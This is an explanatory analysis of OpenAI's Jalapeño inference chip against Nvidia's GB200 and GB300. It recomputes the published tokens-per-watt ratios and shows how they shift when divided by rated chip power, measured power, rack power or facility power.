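# OpenAI's 700-watt Jalapeño chip against Nvidia's 1,400-watt GB300, and what the efficiency gain is worth when electricity is limited

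## The chip, the claim and the terms needed to read it

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, designed Jalapeño as an accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. It handles only inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. It is not designed for training, the long computation that produces the model. OpenAI plans to install Jalapeño in data centers alongside accelerators from Nvidia, the industry's largest supplier, and compared it with two Nvidia systems, GB200 and GB300, in its first published tests.

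OpenAI published those tests on 25 August 2026 in *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). The company reported 1.5 to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt as the Nvidia systems on three publicly available models, along with quicker answers. The 1.9 result came from GPT-OSS 120B, the smallest of the three models, and was measured against the older GB200, whose chip is rated at 1,200 watts. Against the 1,400-watt GB300, the gain was about 1.7 times on DeepSeek R1 and about 1.5 times on Kimi K2.5, two larger models from Chinese companies. The common summary that a 700-watt OpenAI chip beats the 1,400-watt GB300 by up to 1.9 times is therefore wrong.

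The press coverage made the mistake easy to make. TNW's *OpenAI's Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed* (2026) never mentions GB200. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* names only GB300 in the headline but gives the whole range of 1.5 to 1.9 in the text, along with both Nvidia ratings. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) refers readers to another story on the site, headlined "OpenAI's 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU". (An ASIC is a chip made for one kind of task.) That headline could also mislead readers into judging efficiency by the two wattages alone, when a chip that draws half the power and does half the work is no more efficient than its rival.

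### Who built Jalapeño, and what it is up against

OpenAI did the core design. Broadcom, which makes networking chips and helps other companies turn their designs into silicon, handled the physical implementation and supplied the networking. The manufacturer Celestica provided the board and rack and assembled the whole system.

Estimates of how long the chip took to develop differ because they use different starting points. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, a report for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, say design work began in mid-2024. They count about 16 months from the first hires to tape-out in November 2025, when the finished design went to the factory. OpenAI's figure is nine months, which ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) says is counted from the first code describing the circuits, so the two figures are compatible.

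OpenAI (2026) announced the chip on 24 June 2026. It said only that early testing pointed to performance per watt "substantially better" than the state of the art, and promised a technical report. Sample chips were already running one of its coding models in the lab. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, presented the report two months later with Ravi Narayanaswami and Chris Leary at Hot Chips, an annual conference for chip designers. OpenAI published its results the same day. It had produced them itself; Shan and colleagues checked the benchmark runs in OpenAI's lab but did not run the full suite.

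Other companies cannot buy Jalapeño. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* reports that OpenAI had no plans to offer the chip to others, and that Ho could not imagine when it could because the company's own need was so great. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* concludes from this, and from the chip's restriction to inference, that it is not a direct competitor to Nvidia. The comparison still matters to OpenAI because any power it uses for Jalapeño is unavailable for Nvidia hardware.

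Strictly, the name GB300 refers to a module that joins one general-purpose processor, called Grace, to two of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra accelerators. Nvidia sells these modules in a liquid-cooled rack, the GB300 NVL72, with 72 accelerators and 36 Grace processors. The 1,400-watt figure is for a single accelerator, which has two large pieces of silicon that work as one and 288 gigabytes of fast memory beside them. Engineers call this combination of silicon and memory, mounted together, a package. Nvidia's specifications list a maximum power of "up to" 1,400 watts for a Blackwell Ultra package and up to 1,200 watts for the plain Blackwell package found in GB200.

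Unlike Jalapeño, Blackwell Ultra also trains models, which is one reason OpenAI remains a large Nvidia customer. In the post announcing the results, OpenAI said it would keep deploying Nvidia accelerators widely, for inference as well as training. "We continue to need a lot of Nvidia," Ho said, according to TNW. That need could shrink slightly, since in June OpenAI was considering using its own chips for training too, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip*.

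### Tokens, prefill and decode

In OpenAI's claim, "AI work" means tokens, the units of text a language model takes in and produces. A token is roughly a short word or a piece of a longer one.

A request passes through two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, the chip can process all of the prompt's tokens in parallel because they are available at once, and the limit is usually how much arithmetic it can do. In decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time because each new token depends on the ones before it. For each token, the chip must fetch from memory the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) and the KV cache, a growing store of intermediate results. This requires moving a lot of data for relatively little arithmetic, so memory speed tends to limit how fast the model can generate tokens.

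OpenAI's headline measure, mixed throughput per kilowatt, combines the two phases. It is the total number of input and output tokens handled per second, divided by power in kilowatts. The test requests had a nominal 8,000 tokens of prompt and 1,000 tokens of answer, so roughly eight in every nine tokens counted were prompt tokens, which take much less chip time to process than the answer tokens a user sees.

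### Why serving more people makes each of them wait

Throughput is the number of tokens a system handles per second across all users. Delay is how long one user waits, commonly measured as either the time from sending a request to receiving the last token of the answer (end-to-end latency) or the time between successive tokens. A gap of 5 milliseconds between tokens means the user receives 200 tokens per second.

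Operators trade speed for each user against total output by choosing the batch size, which is how many requests the chip processes together. In an invented example, a chip serving one user completes a decode step in 10 milliseconds, so both the user and the system get 100 tokens per second. If the operator raises the batch to 64 users, the chip still fetches the weights only once and applies them to all 64 requests, so the step takes perhaps 20 milliseconds, only twice as long. Each user then gets 50 tokens per second, while the system produces 3,200.

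Real machines show the same pattern. In one configuration described in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut the throughput of each accelerator from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. Lower throughput raises the cost per token, because a machine costs much the same per hour however many users it serves. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, built a mathematical model of this trade-off to work out how fast a system can generate text for one user at a given cost per token.

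No single number can sum up an accelerator, so benchmark results are plotted as a curve. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) introduced the public benchmark that OpenAI used, which SemiAnalysis has since renamed InferenceX. Its curve, called a Pareto frontier, connects only the test points that no other point beats on both throughput and speed per user. OpenAI's figure of 1.5 to 1.9 times compares the peaks of the curves, where each system handles the most tokens per kilowatt. OpenAI's published multiples are far larger toward the high-speed end of the curves, but there each system serves only a few people, very fast.

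### Tokens per second per watt is tokens per joule

A watt is a rate: one joule of energy per second. Dividing one rate by another makes the seconds cancel:

(tokens ÷ second) ÷ (joules ÷ second) = tokens ÷ joule

A chip's throughput per watt is the number of tokens it handles per joule, as Shan and colleagues point out. A system that handles 10,000 tokens per second per kilowatt handles 10 tokens per joule, or 36 million per kilowatt-hour, the unit on an electricity bill. The inverse is the energy per token, here a tenth of a joule. Raising throughput per watt by a factor of 1.7 therefore cuts the energy per token by about 41 percent, and a factor of 1.5 cuts it by a third.

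The number of tokens a chip generates per joule depends on its workload. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, measured 46 models on two generations of Nvidia accelerators. On a B200 accelerator, one of those models, Qwen 3 32B, used 0.151 joules per generated token in ordinary conversation and 0.312 joules when reasoning through problems, with each task run at its largest workable batch size. Long chains of reasoning fill the memory, so fewer requests fit in a batch.

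Batch size also has a large effect on energy per token. Chung and colleagues found that bigger batches raised throughput, delay and power draw, but could cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that energy per token fell by a factor of 43 to 47 when a single H100, an older Nvidia accelerator, handled 64 requests at a time instead of one. This reduction is probably larger because it is measured from a single request, which is about the least efficient way to run an accelerator. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) concludes that energy depends on the shape of the request, and that longer answers can lower the energy per token while raising the total for the request. An efficiency ratio between two chips therefore applies to the workload and batch sizes tested, and may change with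 either.

Rated power, also called thermal design power or TDP, is the most a package should draw over a sustained period, and designers size the cooling and electrical supply to it. OpenAI divided each system's throughput by this rating, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for GB200 and 1,400 for GB300, rather than by measured power. The two can differ a good deal. OpenAI says Jalapeño stayed at or below 550 watts in the tests. The published figures are therefore tokens per joule only if every chip runs at its rated power, and the savings of 41 percent and a third depend on the same assumption.

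### Why OpenAI counts watts and not chips

Hardware buyers have often compared accelerators chip for chip. OpenAI acknowledges this practice but calls performance per unit of power "the more useful standard". According to ServeTheHome, OpenAI's engineers said at Hot Chips that they design for time to last token and tokens per joule rather than throughput per chip.

Comparing the chips per watt favors Jalapeño. On DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño did 1.7 times as much work per watt as the GB300, but because its rated power is half as high, one Jalapeño package handled only about 83 percent as much work as one GB300 package.

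There is still a good argument for counting watts. Suppose a site can supply 100 megawatts to accelerators, leaving aside everything else that needs power. At rated power, that is enough for about 71,000 GB300 packages or 143,000 Jalapeños, and on the DeepSeek result the Jalapeños would together handle 1.7 times as many tokens. But the operator would have to buy twice as many chips. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether chips or megawatts are harder to get. Shan and colleagues say OpenAI is currently limited by data-center power, not by budget or floor space. They add that, in general, new grid connections take far longer to arrive than new accelerators.

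Nvidia makes a similar argument. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the Computex trade show in 2026, "If you have 1 gigawatt of power, then throughput per watt is revenue." Nvidia advertises Blackwell Ultra partly by its tokens per second per megawatt. The two companies therefore agree on throughput per watt as the measure, but the size of the gain and its value remain open questions.

### What to settle before using the ratio

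Multiplying a data center's megawatts by 1.9, or dividing the price of a token by 1.9, skips several steps. The questions below need to be answered in order, because each answer can change the number used in the next.

1. Do OpenAI's raw figures yield the ratios it published, and which model and which Nvidia system does each ratio belong to?
2. Which watts should go under the line? A package's rating can sit well above what the chip draws in use. It also leaves out the host computers, networking, cooling and conversion losses, which together with the chip make up its all-in power.
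3. How closely does OpenAI's real traffic resemble the test, with its 8,000-token prompts, 1,000-token answers and public models?
4. What would OpenAI install if it had no Jalapeño? Nvidia has begun shipping the generation after Blackwell, called Vera Rubin. OpenAI did not test against it, and Shan and colleagues consider it the fairer rival.
5. Is electricity really what OpenAI is short of? If it is, a better ratio means more tokens served from the same sites. If chips or money run out first, most of the gain shrinks to a lower power bill.

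## Recomputing the published results

OpenAI's three efficiency ratios follow correctly from its raw figures. Before rounding, they are 1.90 for GPT-OSS 120B against GB200, 1.67 for DeepSeek R1 against GB300, and 1.53 for Kimi K2.5 against GB300. We can also use the raw figures to calculate how much work one package does and how much energy one request takes, which OpenAI left out of its tables.

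### How the test works

InferenceX simulates a service under load. A client program sends requests to a server running the model and records how long each one takes. According to SemiAnalysis's October 2025 description, the client keeps a fixed number of requests in progress, and the tester repeats the run with 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or more at once. The tester also varies how many chips share the model, and each combination of request count and chip count gives one test point.

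The prompts are random sequences of tokens, so every chip has to process every prompt in full. Real services often save work through prefix caching, which stores and reuses results for prompt openings they have already processed. SemiAnalysis used random text to rule this out because the savings vary so much between services that choosing a typical figure would have needed its own study.

SemiAnalysis used three combinations of prompt and answer length: 1,024 tokens in and 1,024 out to represent chat, 1,024 in and 8,192 out for reasoning, and 8,192 in and 1,024 out for summarizing documents. All results in OpenAI's appendix use the summarizing setting. The client randomly shortens each prompt to between 80 and 100 percent of its stated length. If OpenAI kept that rule, its average prompt had about 7,400 tokens, which may be why OpenAI calls the lengths "nominal".

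GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek's model and Kimi K2.5 have about 120 billion, 670 billion and 1 trillion weights, respectively. SemiAnalysis originally picked DeepSeek's design as the best public stand-in for OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, and GPT-OSS 120B as the closest to the smaller GPT-5 mini. The DeepSeek row is therefore the most useful for estimating OpenAI's savings, although SemiAnalysis made that judgment in 2025 about designs that OpenAI has never published. According to ServeTheHome, OpenAI included Kimi K2.5 to show that the chip scales across many devices.

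OpenAI ran all three models with single-token prediction, in which each pass through the model adds one token to a user's answer. Many commercial services instead use multi-token prediction, which guesses several tokens with little compute and checks them in one pass. ServeTheHome, reporting live from the talk, wrote that the Nvidia baselines used multi-token prediction. But OpenAI's appendix labels the main comparisons single-token, so ServeTheHome was probably describing a separate comparison that OpenAI showed in the same talk.

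For the Nvidia side, OpenAI took the best public InferenceX results as of July 2026 and divided them, like its own, by rated power.

### The results, and which Nvidia chip each one belongs to

In each cell below, Jalapeño's figure comes first and the Nvidia chip's second. All of them come from OpenAI's appendix.

| Model | Nvidia chip and rated power | Peak mixed throughput (tokens per second per kilowatt) | End-to-end delay | Minimum time between tokens |
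|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200, 1,200 W | 85,448 vs 44,960 (1.9×) | 1.03 s vs 1.80 s (1.7×) | 0.69 ms vs 1.87 ms (2.7×) |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300, 1,400 W | 19,641 vs 11,781 (1.7×) | 1.65 s vs 5.99 s (3.6×) | 1.43 ms vs 5.90 ms (4.1×) |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300, 1,400 W | 18,195 vs 11,862 (1.5×) | 1.56 s vs 5.31 s (3.4×) | 1.44 ms vs 5.48 ms (3.8×) |

The throughput column and the two delay columns come from opposite ends of the curve. At 5.90 milliseconds per token, a 1,000-token answer takes 5.9 seconds, which is nearly all of the GB300's 5.99-second delay on DeepSeek R1. That delay must therefore come from a system with very few users, while peak throughput comes from a full one. The results don't show that Jalapeño can do 1.7 times the work per watt and answer 3.6 times sooner at the same time. The two peaks on each row may also occur at different speeds per user.

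Two statements about these results do not match the table. In the main text of its post, OpenAI claims "2.1 to 4.1 times higher performance" for highly interactive work. The 4.1 is DeepSeek's ratio for time between tokens, but the lowest ratio in that column is 2.7, so the 2.1 presumably comes from another comparison. ServeTheHome wrote that Kimi K2.5 showed the largest relative gap of the three models, but DeepSeek's gap is larger on every measure in the table, and Kimi's peak-throughput gain is the smallest of the three.

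OpenAI published no GB300 result for GPT-OSS, as TechRadar pointed out, so the 1.9 cannot be converted into a GB300 figure. Adjusting it for rated power, 1,200 watts for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300, would not work because the GB300 also does more work per package, by an amount that depends on the speed per user. In the public DeepSeek R1 results that SemiAnalysis lists, the GB300 outperforms the GB200 per package by 9 percent at 93 tokens per second per user, 29 percent at 162, and 5 percent at 231. Its rated power is 17 percent higher, so per rated watt it is roughly 7 percent worse, 10 percent better, and 10 percent worse at those three speeds. A GB300 figure for GPT-OSS could therefore be above or below 1.9.

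### One package against another

Multiplying tokens per second per kilowatt by a package's power rating in kilowatts gives the package's throughput. On DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño produces 19,641 × 0.7, or about 13,750 tokens per second. The GB300 produces 11,781 × 1.4, or about 16,490, which is 20 percent more. On Kimi K2.5, the GB300 leads by 30 percent, with about 16,610 tokens per second against 12,740. On GPT-OSS, Jalapeño leads the GB200 by 11 percent, with about 59,810 against 53,950.

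These per-package figures are closer to what the benchmark measures. The tester counts tokens and chips, and OpenAI then divides by the power rating. A different power figure would change all three efficiency ratios but not the per-package throughput.

TechRadar put the GB300's lead per package at 20 to 25 percent, which fits DeepSeek R1 but is too low for Kimi K2.5. On Kimi, one GB300 does 30 percent more than one Jalapeño, which means the Jalapeño does 23 percent less than the GB300. TechRadar probably used the second figure as the GB300's lead. It also called the GB300 much more powerful "in all tests", but OpenAI used the GB300 in only two of the three.

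A buyer needs more Jalapeños than GB300s for the same output because each Jalapeño package has lower throughput. Matching 1,000 GB300s on DeepSeek R1 would take about 1,200 Jalapeños, with a combined rating of 840 kilowatts instead of 1,400. Matching them on Kimi K2.5 would take about 1,300, rated at 913 kilowatts. In the DeepSeek case, the buyer saves 560 kilowatts of rated chip power but has to install, connect and maintain 200 extra packages.

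### The energy in one request

Take a request with 8,000 tokens of prompt and 1,000 of answer, running on DeepSeek R1 with each system at its peak throughput. One kilowatt for one second is 1,000 joules, so Jalapeño handles 19,641 tokens for every 1,000 joules of rated power:

9,000 ÷ 19,641 × 1,000 = 458 joules, or 0.13 watt-hours

For the GB300:

9,000 ÷ 11,781 × 1,000 = 764 joules, or 0.21 watt-hours

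Jalapeño uses 306 fewer joules per request, a saving of 40 percent, or about 85 kilowatt-hours over a million such requests. The same request on Kimi K2.5 takes 495 joules on Jalapeño and 759 on the GB300. On GPT-OSS, it takes 105 joules on Jalapeño and 200 on the GB200.

These figures cover only the accelerators, at their rated power. They would be about 7 percent lower with the shorter prompts that InferenceX's random trimming produces, or 428 and 713 joules on DeepSeek R1. The trimming affects both chips equally, so the ratio doesn't change.

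Dividing 458 joules by 9,000 tokens gives an average of 0.051 joules per token. Most of the tokens are prompt tokens, which take less energy than answer tokens, so a request with a short prompt and a long answer would use more energy per token than this average. Dividing the same 458 joules by only the 1,000 answer tokens gives 0.46 joules per token, nine times as high for the same work on the same chip. Chung and colleagues counted only generated tokens, so OpenAI's figures, which count prompt tokens too, can't be compared with theirs without a conversion.

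### Where "104 times more throughput" comes from

In the same appendix, OpenAI reports that Jalapeño had 53.7 times more throughput on GPT-OSS, 104.3 times more on DeepSeek R1 and 56.1 times more on Kimi K2.5. These figures compare the systems at the highest speed per user that the GB300 reached. On DeepSeek R1, that speed was 169 tokens per second, and Jalapeño handled 12,258 mixed tokens per second per kilowatt while the GB300 handled 118.

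Most of the gap comes from the fall in the GB300's throughput, from a peak of 11,781 tokens per second per kilowatt to 118, or 1 percent of the peak. At the same speed per user, Jalapeño runs at 62 percent of its peak. The 104-fold gap is Jalapeño's 1.67-fold advantage at the peaks, multiplied by 100 for the GB300's drop and by 0.62 for Jalapeño's. The Nvidia system had also fallen to about 1 percent of its peak in the other two comparisons.

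The GB300's throughput is so low because it is serving very few users. At 118 tokens per second per kilowatt, one package handles about 165 tokens per second, but a single 9,000-token request that finishes in 5.99 seconds needs about 1,500 tokens per second. The figures are therefore consistent with one request spread over eight or nine packages, rated at more than 11 kilowatts in total. Shan and colleagues identify the matching GB200 point on GPT-OSS as "concurrency 1", or one request at a time. A Jalapeño package running DeepSeek R1 at the same speed per user would handle nearly six requests at once.

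An operator would not run a GB300 fleet that way, because each request would use about 76,000 joules (21 watt-hours) at the chip's rated power, a hundred times what it uses at the GB300's peak. Few customers were buying that speed for this model. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*, found that a mid-ranking provider of DeepSeek R1 on the marketplace OpenRouter delivered about 35 tokens per second to each user, a fifth of the speed in OpenAI's comparison.

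Jalapeño's 104-fold lead also seems to depend on single-token prediction. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Chip comparison* uses the same prompt and answer lengths as OpenAI's comparison, and shows the GB300 handling 4,744 tokens per second per chip at 167 tokens per second per user. That is about 3,390 tokens per second per rated kilowatt, nearly 30 times OpenAI's figure for the GB300 at almost the same speed. Against SemiAnalysis' figure, Jalapeño's lead would be a little under fourfold. The SemiAnalysis runs almost certainly use multi-token prediction, because their curve continues to 240 tokens per second per user, well past the 169 where OpenAI's single-token GB300 curve ends. At 162 tokens per second per user, the GB300 system in SemiAnalysis' data handles about 217 requests at once.

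Jalapeño's advantage grows as users get faster answers. On Kimi K2.5, Shan and colleagues put it at more than nine times the next best chip at 100 tokens per second per user, a speed between the two extremes. Some customers will pay for speed, and SemiAnalysis cites premium-priced "fast modes" as evidence. But multiplying a GB300 fleet's output by 104 assumes that the fleet would otherwise run at 1 percent of its capacity. For a data center serving as many requests as its power allows, the ratios at peak throughput are the place to start.

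### Who ran the tests, and what SemiAnalysis checked

Shan and colleagues acknowledge in an otherwise enthusiastic article that OpenAI supplied all the Jalapeño numbers. They ran InferenceX in OpenAI's labs alongside the company's engineers and report seeing more than 700 tokens per second for a single user on DeepSeek R1 and about 1,400 on GPT-OSS. Both are close to the top speeds in OpenAI's appendix, 700 and 1,459.

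All three models also did about as well on Jalapeño as on Nvidia chips on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. This check matters because a chip can gain speed by using less precise arithmetic, and too little precision causes mistakes that a speed test would miss. The problems are easy for models of this size, so the check can catch a badly broken setup but would probably miss a small loss of quality.

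Shan and colleagues did not run the full suite, and they had seen no Jalapeño results from AgentX, SemiAnalysis's newer test built on long, multi-turn coding sessions. Their visit is good evidence that the chip works and reaches roughly the speeds OpenAI reported. It is weaker evidence for the exact peak figures behind the 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9, because those figures depend on finding the best settings for a full system, and Shan and colleagues do not say which of those points they watched.

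The software was also changing quickly when OpenAI took its measurements. Shan and colleagues saw Jalapeño's throughput more than double at some speeds in less than two weeks. Within eight days, the team went from splitting a model across 8 chips to splitting it across 32. Patel and colleagues found that software changes alone also raised the maximum throughput of Nvidia's GB200 on DeepSeek R1 by 20 percent in a little over a month. A 20 percent gain for only one of the chips being compared would change a ratio of 1.67 to either 1.39 or 2.0, depending on which chip improved.

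According to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, every point on the public dashboard comes from a run whose settings and logs anyone can inspect, and anyone with the same hardware can repeat it. OpenAI instead supplied its August figures directly. SemiAnalysis has since added Jalapeño to the chips it covers and lists Teacup, OpenAI's internal software for serving models, among the systems tested. Outsiders can therefore inspect the logs of any Jalapeño run on the dashboard, but they cannot repeat one because OpenAI does not sell the chip.

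## Choosing which power figure to divide by

On DeepSeek R1, one Jalapeño does 83.4 percent as much work as one GB300, so the efficiency ratio is 0.834 times the ratio of the GB300's power to Jalapeño's. Using rated power (1,400 watts against 700) gives the published figure of 1.67. Using power for the whole rack gives roughly 1.1 to 1.3.

An operator might use any of four figures, shown here per package. The rack and meter values for Jalapeño are estimates, worked out below.

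| Power figure | What it covers | Jalapeño | GB300 | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated chip power | The most a package should draw over a sustained period | 700 W | 1,400 W | Sizing the chip's cooling and supply; comparing chips nobody has measured side by side |
| Measured chip power | What the package drew during a run | 550 W or less | OpenAI gives no figure | Working out how much energy the chip itself used |
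| Rack power | Packages, host computers, switches and losses inside the rack | 1.26–1.41 kW | 1.83–1.97 kW | Working out how many chips fit in a given amount of IT power |
| All-in power at the meter | Rack power plus a share of cooling and conversion losses | about 1.4–1.6 kW | 2.12 kW | Working out how many chips a utility connection can support |

### Rated power and the 550-watt reading

Chip makers publish rated power, so anyone can compare two chips without having either. However, the rating partly reflects how much margin the designers left. OpenAI reported a 550-watt ceiling for Jalapeño, which is 79 percent of its 700-watt rating, so dividing by rated power makes the chip look less efficient than it was in use.

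Dividing by actual draw for Jalapeño but by rated power for the GB300 can overstate Jalapeño's advantage. One Jalapeño package handles about 13,750 tokens per second on DeepSeek R1. Dividing by 0.55 kilowatts, or 79 percent of its rating, gives 25,000 tokens per second per kilowatt, which is 2.1 times the GB300's published 11,781. But the GB300's figure assumes that it drew its full 1,400 watts. If it also ran at 79 percent of its rating, or 1,100 watts, the ratio returns to 1.67. At 60 percent, or 840 watts, the ratio falls to about 1.3.

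OpenAI used rated power for both companies' chips, so it avoided this mistake. It gave 550 watts as a ceiling for all its workloads but did not report a separate reading for each test point. If Jalapeño drew less than that at its DeepSeek peak, all the ratios based on measured power would be somewhat higher.

### What Nvidia's chips draw during inference

On older Nvidia chips, power draw depends heavily on the phase of the request. *The xPU-athalon*, a 2026 comparison of accelerators from several companies, measured power separately for prefill and decode while the chips ran a small Llama model. Prefill used 75 to 100 percent of rated power on every platform. Decode used only 50 to 60 percent on Nvidia's A100 and H100, but 80 percent on AMD's MI300 and 100 percent on a chip from Cerebras.

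If the GB300 behaved like the A100 and H100, it would draw 1,050 to 1,400 watts in prefill and 700 to 840 in decode. OpenAI's test mixes the two phases, so the average could fall almost anywhere between 700 and 1,400 watts. With Jalapeño at 550 watts, the DeepSeek ratio would be between 1.1 and 2.1, which is too wide to be very useful.

The upper half is more likely at peak throughput because larger batches draw more power. When Chung and colleagues ran DeepSeek R1 on eight B200 accelerators, also from the Blackwell generation, even the largest batch that fit in memory did not fully occupy the chips. The GB300 has more memory than the B200 and can spread a model over 72 packages, so it can probably run larger batches and draw closer to its rated power.

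Operators can also set a lower power limit themselves. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at Meta did this when planning a 150-megawatt site with 83,000 GB200 packages. Each package can draw up to 1,200 watts, but the engineers calculated that the cluster would do the most work with each package limited to 80 percent of that, or 960 watts. Each package would run a little slower, but the site could power more of them.

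Their calculation was for training, which is heavy on arithmetic. Decode depends more on memory speed, and the GB200's memory speed did not change when Meta lowered the power limit from 1,200 watts to 1,000, though it fell by 15 percent at 800 watts. An operator serving long answers could probably lower each GB200's limit by 200 watts and lose little output.

Suppose the GB300 could likewise do all its DeepSeek work within 80 percent of its rating, or 1,120 watts. With Jalapeño still at 700 watts, the ratio would drop from 1.67 to 1.33. OpenAI could then limit Jalapeño to the 550 watts it needed in the tests, which would raise the ratio to 1.70. Lowering the power figure for only one chip therefore changes the ratio much more than lowering it for both.

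Power readings from both chips on the same benchmark would settle which figure to use. According to SemiAnalysis, each InferenceX run records chip power, so anyone can look up what a GB300 drew at a given test point. SemiAnalysis' *Energy per token* explains that the benchmark reports average power as a percentage of the rating and withholds the energy figure when the sensor data is invalid or ambiguous. TechInsights' *NVIDIA HGX B300 Benchmarking for AI Infrastructure* describes wall-socket measurements of a server with eight B300 accelerators running DeepSeek R1 and other models. The results, which TechInsights sells, would be a useful check on the chip readings, although an eight-accelerator server divides processors and networking among its accelerators differently from a 72-package rack.

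### Counting the whole rack

No accelerator runs by itself, and Jalapeño needs two racks. One holds 128 chips in 16 trays, along with eight trays of network switches. The other holds 16 host computers, each with two AMD processors, which feed work to the chips through cables across the front. Shan and colleagues put the chip rack at 130 kilowatts. For the host rack they give 50 kilowatts provisioned, meaning set aside for it, and 31 kilowatts in production. Per chip, that comes to:

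(130 + 31) ÷ 128 = 1.26 kilowatts

(130 + 50) ÷ 128 = 1.41 kilowatts

The GB300 rack needs no second cabinet because its Grace processors sit in the same trays as the accelerators. The server maker Lenovo lists 118 kilowatts of liquid-cooled and 18 kilowatts of air-cooled equipment in its version, or 136 kilowatts in total. *Inside Supermicro GB300 NVL72*, a blog post by the reseller ServerSimply, gives an operating range of 132 to 140 kilowatts for Supermicro's version. Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, designed its system for up to 142 kilowatts per rack, according to ITWeb's *Vertiv develops energy-efficient cooling, power reference architecture for NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 platform* (2025). Dividing the lowest and highest of these figures, 132 and 142 kilowatts, by the rack's 72 packages gives 1.83 to 1.97 kilowatts each.

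With Lenovo's 136 kilowatts and the lower Jalapeño figure, the DeepSeek comparison works out as follows:

Jalapeño: 128 × 13,750 ÷ 161 = about 10,900 tokens per second per kilowatt

GB300: 72 × 16,490 ÷ 136 = about 8,700 tokens per second per kilowatt

Jalapeño's lead is then 1.25. With 50 kilowatts for the host rack, Jalapeño's result falls to about 9,800 and its lead to 1.12. The table below repeats the calculation for all three models across the full range of rack figures. The GB200 figure of 120 kilowatts comes from *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026), a networking paper that also gives 135 kilowatts for the GB300 rack.

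| Model and Nvidia system | Jalapeño's lead by rated power | Estimated lead by rack power |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, against GB200 | 1.90 | 1.3–1.5 |
| DeepSeek R1, against GB300 | 1.67 | 1.1–1.3 |
| Kimi K2.5, against GB300 | 1.53 | 1.0–1.2 |

The lead shrinks because each Jalapeño needs at least as many watts of supporting equipment as each GB300 package. Lenovo's GB300 rack has about 490 watts per package beyond the chip's rating, and the Jalapeño racks have 560 to 710. The supporting equipment therefore adds about a third to the GB300's 1,400 watts, but at least 80 percent to Jalapeño's 700.

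These are rough estimates, mainly because they mix power set aside for equipment with power the equipment drew. The networking paper describes its rack figures as design maximums, and Vertiv's 142 kilowatts is the most its cooling and power system can support. The comparable Jalapeño figure includes 50 kilowatts for the host rack, and on that basis Jalapeño's lead on DeepSeek is only about 1.1 to 1.2 times. The 1.3 at the top of the range comes from using the host rack's power in production for Jalapeño but the largest design figure for the GB300.

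The 130 kilowatts for Jalapeño's chip rack is harder to classify, but it looks more like a budget that assumes every chip runs at its rated power than a measurement taken during the tests. Shan and colleagues say the rack "draws" that much, but at 550 watts each, its 128 chips would use only 70 kilowatts, leaving 60 for eight switch trays and power-supply losses. At the rated 700 watts, the chips would use 90 kilowatts, leaving 40.

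If so, the two racks may have drawn about 142 kilowatts in the tests instead of 161. The lead over a GB300 rack at its full 136 kilowatts would then be 1.4, but this comparison would repeat the mistake of measuring only one side. If the GB300 packages ran at 80 percent of their rating, the lead would be 1.2.

The two racks' power figures also cover slightly different equipment. Two of the eight switch trays in Jalapeño's rack connect it to as many as 15 other racks, so the 130 kilowatts covers some of the network between racks. The GB300 rack includes the switches that link its 72 packages and the network cards that connect it to other equipment, but not the switches between racks. Counting those switches would shift the comparison slightly in Jalapeño's favor.

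### Cooling, conversion and the utility meter

A data center buys more electricity than its racks use. Some runs the pumps, chillers and fans that remove heat, and some turns into heat itself as transformers and power supplies convert the utility's high voltage to the low voltage that computers need. The standard measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = total facility power ÷ power reaching the computing equipment

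A PUE of 1.5 means half a watt of overhead for every watt of computing. According to SemiAnalysis' *Power usage effectiveness*, new liquid-cooled AI sites are heading for 1.1 and below. Meta's plan comes close, with a ratio of 1.11. Each of its main switchboards supplies about 3 megawatts, of which Ardestani and colleagues assigned 2.7 to computing equipment and 0.3 to cooling and other machinery.

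Planners apply PUE as a multiplier. *From Servers to Sites* (2026), which presents a tool for predicting a data center's power use from its inference traffic, adds up the servers' load and multiplies the total by the site's PUE. At a PUE of 1.1, the 161-kilowatt Jalapeño pair needs 177 kilowatts at the meter, and Lenovo's 136-kilowatt rack needs 150. The multiplier applies to both, so Jalapeño's lead is still 1.25. Cooling and conversion overhead affects how many racks a site can hold, but it changes the comparison only if one system is harder to cool or goes into a less efficient building.

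SemiAnalysis publishes power figures that include this overhead. Its NVIDIA GB300 page lists 2.12 kilowatts per package, including the host processor, network cards and a share of cooling. SemiAnalysis gives 1.87 kilowatts for the GB200. Both are 12 percent above the per-package power implied by the rack figures used here, which are 136 kilowatts for the GB300 and 120 kilowatts for the GB200. Adding the same 12 percent to Jalapeño's figures gives 1.41 to 1.58 kilowatts per chip.

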